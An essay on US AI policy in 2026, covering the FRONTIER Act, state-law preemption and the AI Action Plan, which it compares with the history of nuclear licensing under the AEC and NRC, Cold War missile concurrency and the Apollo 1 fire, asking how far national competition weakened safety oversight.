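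The administration's view of AI risk had shifted by then. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI writes that officials had previously spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The bills that followed, including the Great American AI Act, offered some federal oversight in exchange for preemption. The draft of that act would have overridden many state laws for three years.

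On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had written that draft, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was using American leadership to argue for a law that would regulate American developers.

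The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Those that had spent $10 billion would have to give a licensed outside body continuous access to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The two upper tiers also have revenue thresholds.

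The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the developer could challenge either in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would apparently rule out using export controls like those on Mythos and Fable to address an imminent risk of catastrophe.

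In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. A state that lost its frontier law under this bill would get a federal law with stronger powers, which is very different from what the House voted for in May 2025.

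On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws less protective than its own. Someone would then have to judge which law is more protective when, for example, a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but a smaller fine. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which supporters of preemption want to end.

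In early December 2026, no federal statute generally preempts state AI laws. SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Executive Order 14365 also remains in force, but by 29 November no court ruling had come from the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory. The FTC's statement was still a proposal. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*), but the FRONTIER Act had not yet cleared its committee. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so another blanket moratorium looks unlikely.

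### Faster licences for nuclear reactors

On 23 May 2025, the day after the House passed the moratorium, Trump signed four orders on nuclear energy. One dealt with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it.

In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the NRC to completely rewrite its regulations. The order sets a limit of 18 months for deciding on an application to build and run a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and fixed caps on those fees would enforce the deadlines by making slow reviews cost the agency money. The order also calls for staff cuts, though the teams that license new reactors may grow, and it shrinks the NRC's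 independent committee of reactor safety experts to the legal minimum.

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its approach to radiation. The agency assumes that the risk of harm rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe, so plants must keep exposure as low as they reasonably can. Trump wrote that this model lacks a "sound scientific basis". The effects of very small doses are too small to measure reliably, so the model is partly an assumption. But the US National Academies judged in 2006 that the model fitted the evidence best, and the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it in 2021. Replacing the current requirement with a fixed exposure limit would make plants cheaper to design and run, but if the model is right, it would allow some extra cancers.

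The evidence linking all this to the AI race is limited. The order on the NRC mentions AI once, in its opening paragraph, as an example of an "energy-intensive" industry that nuclear power could supply. The same paragraph refers to "geopolitical rivals", but as a danger to America's energy supply. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the order is meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, cut regulatory barriers and support the domestic nuclear industry.

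The other orders signed that day go further. One, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), opens with "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". In another, on reactors for national security, Trump told the Energy Department to start designating some AI data centres as critical defence facilities. AI was therefore one of the administration's reasons for wanting more reactors. But the nuclear industry had complained about slow licensing for decades, and Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

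New reactors would also be slow to help in a race where a lead lasts months. A developer that got a licence in 18 months would still need several years to build the plant.

The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to issue its final rules, but it changed in other ways well before then. In June 2025 Trump removed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. In December 2025 NRC staff finished a safety review for TerraPower, a company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming, in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. That review began under Biden and covered only permission to build, so the order explains at most part of the speedup. The review does suggest that the agency could work much faster without new radiation limits.

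### What the AI Action Plan asked of other agencies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. It therefore presents all its instructions as part of that race, though some have much more to do with speed than others.

The plan directed the FTC to check whether investigations begun under President Biden relied on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation, and to seek changes to past orders that unduly burdened it. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan as a reason for cancelling a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews that weren't based on anyone's experience. Ferguson had voted against the original order before he became chairman, so he probably needed little persuading to cancel it. The agency was still scrutinizing AI companies, and in September 2025 it had ordered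 seven, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

NIST was told to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide it published in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. The framework is voluntary, so a company that thought following it would slow its work could already ignore it, and deleting a passage about misinformation seems unlikely to help anyone outpace China. NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework in 2025.

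NIST's framework has some legal force through the states, however. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's guidance, as did Colorado's original act. If NIST drops a risk from the framework, a company that hasn't checked for that risk could find it easier to defend itself in state court. Federal officials can therefore weaken a state law without preempting it.

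The plan asked agencies to exempt more data-centre work from detailed federal environmental reviews and consider a nationwide permit for building on wetlands. Trump signed a separate order the same day to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies. The Army Corps of Engineers, which protects wetlands, has since added data centres to an existing nationwide permit for commercial buildings, a change it had proposed in June, a month before the plan. That permit covers projects that destroy no more than half an acre. The Environmental Protection Agency's administrator had made turning America into the world's AI capital one of five priorities. In September 2025, the agency announced that it would let developers begin some construction before they had an air pollution permit.

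The race argument is stronger for these permits than for most state AI laws. Developers need data centres to train and run their models, and a company that waits a year for a permit loses a year of computing from that site. But many data centres stand on private land and need few federal permits, so local planners and power companies may delay them longer than federal permitting does. Relaxing these rules also doesn't change how AI models are tested. The risk falls on neighbours, who may get dirtier air or lose a wetland.

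## What did the nuclear race do to the body that regulated reactors?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built America's nuclear weapons, promoted civil nuclear power and, from 1954, regulated it too. Congress later broke up the AEC and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which President Trump ordered in 2025 to rewrite its rules. In the AEC's time, politicians described civil reactors as a race against the Soviet Union and Britain, much as politicians now describe AI as a race. Historians can read the AEC's minutes and internal letters to check why its officials made particular safety decisions, which nobody can yet do for the American and British AI safety institutes.

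*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) covers the AEC's safety work from 1946 to 1962. Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the NRC, but they write that the agency did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions, and they criticise the AEC often enough to make this believable.

### How one agency got two duties

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave it a monopoly, since only the government could own fissionable material, such as the uranium used in bombs, or the plants that made and used it. The AEC's main task was to produce weapons. The act also encouraged it to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, but there was no private nuclear industry to regulate. Congress oversaw the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, whom the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed".

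The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under an AEC licence, although the government still owned the fuel. The Act required the AEC both to encourage wide participation in peaceful atomic energy and to protect public health and safety. For reactors still under development, which in practice meant all the early power reactors, the AEC had to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with public safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* calls this balance "a difficult goal to achieve".

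There was a reasonable case for letting the AEC both develop and regulate reactors. In the 1950s most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had trouble hiring them. Harold Price, the lawyer who ran the AEC's licensing, made this argument when Congress considered separating the two roles in 1956. He added that regulators needed daily contact with the engineers who developed reactors. But an official who found a serious fault in a reactor also set back a programme that the same agency was supposed to advance.

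Congress gave little thought to safety when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Mazuzan and Walker found hardly any discussion of health and safety in the act's legislative history. The House and Senate reports simply stated that private companies could take a larger part in nuclear power without endangering the public.

### The race for civil reactors

At first the arms race slowed civil nuclear power. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC put weapons and submarine engines ahead of power stations. The submarine work gave the pressurised-water reactor a head start over other designs.

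By 1953 the argument for nuclear power had shifted to international prestige, which could make the programme seem urgent. America had plenty of coal and oil and did not expect to need nuclear electricity for about a generation, so Mazuzan and Walker doubt that energy demand alone could have done so. Gordon Dean, the AEC's departing chairman, told the Joint Committee that losing the lead would be "a major setback to the position of this country in the world". Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, worried that the Soviet Union could use a peaceful success as propaganda, and said, "The United States will not take second place in the contest." That October Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of electricity would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won.

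The United States had real rivals in developing nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to its grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant at Calder Hall in October 1956. America's first full-scale civil plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957.

Competition was therefore one of the documented reasons for the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, and probably the best explanation of its timing. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, his administration believed that private companies would develop reactors more cheaply than the government, and manufacturers wanted access to secret technical information. These people asked for a faster programme and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of keeping it safe, but none of them asked for weaker safety rules so that America could beat the Soviet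 Union.

When the AEC wrote its first regulations in 1955, officials worried mostly about burdening companies. Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker who had succeeded Dean as chairman, said the rules should not impose "unnecessary limitations or restrictions" on private firms. Price's division handled both licensing and promotion. The staff who judged reactor safety included one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries when they joined the division, but grew to fourteen professionals within a year.

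The AEC's rules on guarding bomb material help show which motive was stronger. Companies that made or used reactor fuel would hold uranium or plutonium that an enemy could turn into a weapon. Price's first draft required double-entry records, physical inventories and detailed protective measures. The commissioners found this too strict, and the next draft dropped nearly all of it. Price argued that companies would guard such expensive material anyway, and that they could keep their records "on the back of an envelope". Strauss objected that an enemy might secretly collect enough for a bomb. But the AEC's general manager warned Strauss that once the agency started writing rules, it would be interfering with private business, and the commissioners approved the lighter version. An agency preoccupied with the Soviet threat would probably have kept the first draft.

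### The Fermi permit

By 1956 few companies had offered to build reactors, because nuclear electricity was sure to cost more than electricity from coal for years. Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed a bill for the government to build several prototypes. Gore spoke of "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". Eisenhower and Strauss opposed the bill because they wanted private industry to build the reactors, so they needed a private project that was visibly making progress.

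The most ambitious one belonged to the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison. It wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fissionable material as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor. The plant, to be named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would be at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, roughly 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

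On 29 November 1955, scientists in Idaho accidentally melted part of the core of a much smaller experimental breeder. They were running a deliberately risky test, but an operator misunderstood an order and used a slow shutdown method instead of a fast one. The episode lasted about two seconds. The company applied for its construction permit two months later.

The application went to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts. On 6 June 1956 they wrote to the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. They had found no calculation that proved it unsafe, but they doubted that anyone could do the necessary experiments before the company's planned starting date. They asked the AEC to expand its own breeder research.

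Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that the experiments would settle the matter, while some of his colleagues put their confidence as low as 50%. Brooks worried most about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them from "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affect safety.

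What the AEC did with the letter over the next two months went roughly as follows:

1. On 28 June, Representative Clarence Cannon complained at a budget hearing that America was losing its lead and named the Detroit project as an example of slow progress. Strauss replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would be there. The AEC had not yet decided on the permit.
2. The next day Commissioner Murray read the experts' conclusions aloud at the same hearing, to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee.
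3. Anderson asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it on 13 July but asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential", and his staff sent it back. The governor of Michigan asked too, and the AEC refused him outright.
4. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a provisional permit. It allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it until the AEC was satisfied about safety. Murray voted against.
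5. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August. Murray had asked for the press release to mention that the vote was split, and the other commissioners refused.

The AEC released the letter only on 9 October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit.

Commissioner Harold Vance admitted before the vote that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied on safety. But he said that waiting "might delay a very important program", and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. The AEC's staff agreed. A week later Rogers McCullough, who chaired the expert committee, told its members that the AEC had not really gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to more research. The AEC was gambling that the company would solve its problems during construction. If the company failed, the AEC would have to refuse a licence to a finished plant that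 had cost its owners a fortune.

Competition was one factor, since Strauss made his promise about the ceremony in response to a complaint about America's lead. But he was defending private enterprise against Democrats who wanted government reactors. That domestic dispute and the AEC's duty to promote the industry explain the permit better than fear of the Soviet Union does. The decision to withhold the letter had even less to do with foreign rivals. In the meetings that Mazuzan and Walker describe, officials worried that advisers would be less frank if the public could read their reports, and that Congress would start asking for other internal papers.

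The politicians who talked most about a race were also among the permit's fiercest critics. Holifield, who had called for a crash effort to win, accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner" and wanted new reactors built on isolated government land. He thought America could build quickly and still keep untested reactors away from cities.

The unions won in an appeals court in 1960, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) and upheld the two-stage procedure. On 5 October 1966, while the plant was running at part power, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radioactivity reached the public. Brooks had expected this kind of surprise, but the accident doesn't offer a simple lesson, because the builders had added the metal late in the design as an extra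 safety measure. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed the company's preparations to restart the plant.

### The advisers get a statute

The AEC had set up its expert committee by its own decision in 1953 and could have abolished it the same way. After the Fermi dispute, Anderson proposed establishing the committee by law, publishing its reports on reactor applications, and requiring a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures. Its officials expected delays, and Price thought that reports written for technical readers would be of little use to the public.

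But the AEC badly wanted another bill passed, one on accident insurance. Insurance companies would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and a General Electric executive told Congress that his company would stop work on a large plant in Illinois unless the government covered more. Anderson attached his changes to the insurance bill, and the commissioners accepted them to get it passed. Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. It gave the industry up to $500 million of government cover for each accident and established the expert committee in law.

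The aim of promoting the industry helped the Fermi reactor get its permit in 1956, and in 1957 it was the reason the AEC agreed to more oversight. Competition with the Soviet Union had little to do with either part of the bargain. Anderson distrusted Strauss and thought more open licensing would win public confidence and help the industry grow.

The House rejected Holifield's proposal that an adverse report from the committee should block a licence. The AEC could therefore still overrule the committee, but no longer in secret. The US centre's model assessments had less protection than this when the White House stopped their publication in 2026. The committee is still required by law, so Trump's 2025 order could only cut it to its legal minimum.

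### Fallout and the Federal Radiation Council

The arms race affected safety much more directly through weapons tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Over the next few years scientists found that milk across the United States contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones.

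The AEC exploded the bombs, measured the fallout and told the public how dangerous the fallout was. In early 1959 Anderson made public a Defense Department estimate that strontium-90 was falling from the upper atmosphere much faster than the AEC had said, so more of it would reach the ground before it decayed. Outside experts advising the Public Health Service then recommended giving that agency the main responsibility for radiation safety.

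As a compromise, Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council by executive order in August 1959, and Congress wrote it into law the next month. The council, chaired by the secretary of health, advised the president on how much radiation people should be exposed to, but it had no inspectors and could not shut anything down. The AEC was no longer the government's main voice on the subject, but it kept its licensing powers and got a seat on the council.

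The evidence that competition was the reason is strong here. The AEC tested weapons because the Soviet Union was building them, and it had an obvious interest in describing the fallout as harmless. At a meeting in February 1955, Commissioner Murray told his colleagues that nothing must interfere with that spring's tests in Nevada. Eighteen months later he voted against the Fermi permit. He seems to have been willing to accept risks for weapons that he would not accept for a power station.

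The timing also fits. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in late 1958, so Eisenhower set up the council during a pause in the race. Testing resumed in 1961, and the following summer radioactive iodine in Utah milk exceeded the council's guide. The council answered that its guides covered normal peacetime activities and did not apply to fallout. It had a health argument, since measures such as keeping children off fresh milk could also do harm. Still, fallout was the main source of radiation that had led Eisenhower to create the council.

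### The accident study that stayed in a drawer

In March 1957 the AEC published a study of what a very bad reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that half of the radioactive products escaped from a medium-sized power reactor about 30 miles from a city. In the worst weather the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion of damage, fourteen times the government cover that Congress approved that year. Experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor, but the study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

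The AEC was willing to publish the study partly because it helped the insurance bill, which made sense only if a terrible accident was possible but unlikely. When the law came up for renewal, the AEC asked Brookhaven in 1964 to update the study. Officials hoped that seven years of better engineering would make the results more reassuring. But manufacturers were now planning reactors several times larger, with far more radioactive material. The new calculations produced estimates of up to 45,000 deaths, and a working paper compared the area of the disaster to that of Pennsylvania.

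These figures again assumed that nearly every safeguard had failed. The scientists could not convincingly show how unlikely that was, so the AEC would have had to publish a much larger death toll without a credible probability. It consulted industry representatives, who did not want the results published. In 1965 it wrote to the Joint Committee that an accident could have worse consequences than estimated in 1957, but was very improbable. It never issued a finished report. Congress renewed the insurance law in 1965, and the public got the working papers in 1973, after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power demanded them.

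Commercial promotion explains this episode much better than competition between states. Utilities had started ordering large reactors because they expected them to be cheaper than coal plants, and they wanted to build some near cities. The AEC feared that the study would frighten the public just as the industry was starting to succeed. Publishing it would have given the Soviet Union no useful information about bombs or reactors, and national rivalry does not appear to have been among the AEC's reasons for not doing so.

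### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive products inside it keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system floods it with new water. By the late 1960s, engineers no longer trusted the concrete and steel building around a very large reactor to hold a melted core, so safety depended heavily on the emergency system.

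In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the tests did not prove that a full-size system would fail. But they showed that the computer programs used to predict its behaviour were poor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim standards that let licensing continue.

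The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other critics attacked these standards at licensing hearings for one plant after another. Congress had relaxed the 1957 rule on hearings by then, but members of the public could still demand one. The AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972 to avoid repeating the same argument at each plant. The hearing ran into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony.

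Lawyers for the critics could cross-examine the AEC's witnesses and ask for documents, and the staff's doubts soon became public. Two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against adopting the interim standards. Scientists at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee said they were not confident that the systems would work as predicted. One of them, Philip Rittenhouse, named more than two dozen other specialists who had reservations. Until then, the public had heard mainly from senior officials who called the systems adequate.

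The AEC tightened the standards in December 1973. Among other changes, it limited the metal around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident, down from 2,300. Some plants had to run at lower power to comply. The hearing had clearly changed the rule, though the critics called the changes far too small.

The AEC's main reason for playing down the doubts was commercial. It had licensed or was reviewing dozens of similar reactors, and a finding that their emergency cooling was unreliable would have threatened all of them. Competition with other countries may have contributed indirectly. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, regarded ordinary reactors as a mature technology and put money and attention into a new fast breeder, while safety research on existing designs got too little of either. The Soviet Union, France and Britain were building breeders at the time. But American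 officials also wanted one because they expected uranium to run out, so it is hard to say how much foreign competition contributed to the neglect of safety research.

### Congress splits the agency

By then the AEC's critics had a long list of examples, and even many supporters of nuclear power thought the public would trust an independent regulator more. The AEC had given its regulators their own director in 1961, but the same commissioners still supervised both promotion and licensing. The old objection that there were too few experts had also weakened, because the regulatory staff was now large enough to work on its own.

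The oil crisis made reorganization urgent. After Arab producers cut off oil to the United States in October 1973, President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new energy sources. The AEC's laboratories were the natural core of such an agency, but its licensing staff did not belong there. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024) records that the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the NRC. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons, the laboratories and the promotion of reactors. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies opened in January 1975.

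Foreign pressure was therefore a cause of the split, but it came from oil-exporting countries, not from a rival in reactor technology. It also worked in the opposite direction from what American politicians now argue about AI. Congress was in a hurry to produce more energy, including nuclear energy, and separated the regulator from the promoter as part of that effort.

The separation had limits. The NRC began with the AEC's staff, regulations and licences, and industry and Congress still complained that it was too slow. But the act required it to report significant safety incidents to Congress and the public, and unlike the AEC, it had no programme of its own to protect. The act also gave commissioners five-year terms and listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office as the grounds on which a president could remove one.

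## What did the missile and space races do to safety oversight?

Missiles and moon rockets didn't need a licence, although private nuclear reactors had needed one since 1954. The Air Force judged the safety of its own missiles, and NASA, the civilian space agency, judged the safety of its own spacecraft. Both were in a hurry, because the Air Force was trying to match a Soviet missile force that mostly didn't exist and NASA had to reach the Moon before 1970.

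### The missile gap

The missile gap was a belief, common in Washington from 1957 to early 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. It began when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket on 4 October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower had good intelligence about Soviet plans, according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), but the American public didn't know how much work its own country was doing, which made the news more alarming.

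American analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. One official estimate projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reinforced belief in it by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In early 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy searched satellite photographs for the large Soviet launchers and saw none, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*. By September the official estimate had fallen to no more than 25 missiles.

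The CIA's internal paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the paper also identifies a real mistake in the public debate, which was to compare a guess about future Soviet missiles with the number America had planned so far.

The American missile programme predated claims of a missile gap. A history from the U.S. Space Force traces the acceleration of Atlas, the first American ICBM, to a 1954 committee that met because of growing evidence of Soviet work on missiles and hydrogen bombs. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's administration enlarged the planned Atlas force from four squadrons to thirteen, brought forward the submarine-launched Polaris and approved Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM. In February 1961 McNamara said there was no evidence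 of a large Soviet build-up. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the Minuteman production capacity. An intelligence estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963, when the United States had several hundred.

### Building a weapon while designing it

The Air Force developed its ballistic missiles through concurrency, the practice of building and deploying a weapon while engineers are still designing it. The slower method is to test a prototype, correct the design and only then order missiles and bases. Under concurrency, contractors were building launch sites while test missiles were still exploding in Florida. According to a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the short development time left no alternative. Six months before Atlas was due to enter service, the fifth one in a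 row exploded at Cape Canaveral. The first three Atlas missiles still went on full alert in California on 31 October 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009).

When engineers find a flaw late in a concurrent programme, they have to correct it in every missile and silo already built, and crews have to work with the flaw until then.

Atlas F, the last version, had the worst record. It stood in an underground silo, and its crews had to practise pumping liquid oxygen into a missile that already held kerosene. Four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service (Leveson 2013, *An Introduction to System Safety*). Three of the silos were near Roswell, New Mexico, and the fourth was in Oklahoma (*Site Accidents At Operational Bases*). Titan I, a missile of the same generation, had accidents too. After a test in California,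 the brake on a silo's lift failed, and a fully fuelled missile dropped to the bottom and exploded. AAFM, the association of Air Force missile veterans, reports no injuries.

The deadliest accident came on 9 August 1965 near Searcy, Arkansas, when a fire in a Titan II silo killed 53 workers. They were renovating the silo with a fuelled missile still in it, although the Air Force had removed the nuclear warhead, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 9, 1965*. Press reports collected in *1965 — Aug 9, Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation* show that the Air Force had finished the same work on 21 of its 54 Titan II silos. Concurrency tends to require modifying a weapon after deploying it, though the military eventually upgrades nearly everything it owns.

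It is hard to say how much of this record concurrency explains. A history from Air Force Global Strike Command attributes the danger of the early missiles to liquid fuel. Leveson blames organisation, because each engineer on Atlas and Titan was responsible for the reliability of one component and nobody had the job of checking what happened when the components worked together. The Air Force also developed Minuteman concurrently, but with solid fuel and a formal safety programme, and its record was much better. In December 1964 a small rocket fired by accident in a Minuteman silo in South Dakota and the part carrying the warhead fell about 75 feet, but the safety devices worked, according to The Broken Arrow Project's *December 5, 1964*. Concurrency was therefore less dangerous with safer fuel and somebody in charge of safety. Still, because of the missile gap, the Air Force got more Atlas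 squadrons than it had planned, and got them sooner, which increased the number of silos that could explode.

Minuteman was the first weapon whose contract required a safety programme. Its engineers started from the accident they wanted to prevent and looked for every combination of events that could cause it, an approach that came to be called system safety. One of their tools was the fault tree. An engineer writes an event such as an accidental launch at the top of a page, then the things that could directly cause it, then the causes of those, until the branches end in things like a broken switch or a confused operator. The method can identify possible accidents in which every part works as designed.

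Leveson treats the four Atlas F explosions as one of the signals that the Air Force needed system safety. But the Air Force's missile division issued its first system safety specification in 1962, a year before the first explosion, so earlier losses probably prompted it. System safety became a new discipline inside the Air Force and its contractors, and no outside body gained a say over missiles.

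### Pure oxygen

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to back a landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Apollo spacecraft, which North American Aviation built for NASA, had a cabin full of pure oxygen. The oxygen would be at about a third of atmospheric pressure in space, but during tests on the launch pad it was slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many everyday materials burn fiercely in those conditions.

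NASA had plenty of warning about the fire risk. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, told the agency that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in a pure-oxygen cabin. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, the spacecraft's builder, wrote that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* describes both warnings and lists oxygen fires at three other American facilities between 1964 and 1966.

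Other warnings were about the builder, North American. General Samuel Phillips, who ran the Apollo programme, inspected the company in late 1965 and sent its president a scathing review. The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) mainly criticised late work and cost overruns, but it also described poor workmanship and many defects that the company's inspectors had missed and NASA's had caught. A year later Thomas Baron, one of the company's inspectors, took his own complaints to NASA. North American dismissed him in early January 1967, and a senior launch official received his 57-page report on 26 January. NASA's historians judged that nothing he had documented was serious enough to cause a disaster.

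The next day the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the spacecraft, on top of an unfuelled rocket. NASA reserved the label "hazardous" for tests with fuel, explosives and the like, so no fire or medical team stood by. At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the rising pressure held it shut. The cabin burst after about 15 seconds. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to get the hatch open, and by then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

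NASA appointed a review board of eight people, six of them from NASA. The board never established what started the fire, but thought an electrical arc near the cabin floor was most likely. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* calls the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and says the organisations in charge failed to notice this. North American had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished and then issued 623 more. The test team received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test, which left too little time to learn them, though the board did not think the late revision contributed to the fire.

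### Was the deadline to blame?

Senator William Fulbright called the "inflexible, but meaningless" goal of reaching the Moon by 1970 the root cause of the Apollo 1 fire, and the New York Times agreed. The review board's findings don't mention the deadline. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributes the fire to complacency, since NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its Mercury and Gemini programmes without a disaster. The astronaut Frank Borman, who sat on the review board, told the U.S. Senate much the same, citing more than 3,000 hours of tests. An agency with no deadline could have made that mistake. NASA also chose the slow hatch partly for safety, because it feared that a quick one might open by accident in space.

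The best evidence against the deadline comes from NASA's administrator, James Webb, who told the committee in November 1967 that some of the improvements made since the fire relied on knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but could not use "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material from the cabin, which the committee considered the most important change. The schedule probably made it harder to act on what some people already knew about the danger of an oxygen fire, rather than keeping NASA from seeing the danger.

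### Who watched NASA afterwards

NASA now classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. Engineers restricted flammable material, mixed nitrogen into the oxygen after long testing, and designed a hatch that opened in three seconds. The agency also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for launching Apollo, and told safety officers at each NASA centre to report directly to its head. It paid Boeing $73 million in one year to help check the programme, although Boeing built part of the rocket and so was inspecting its own work.

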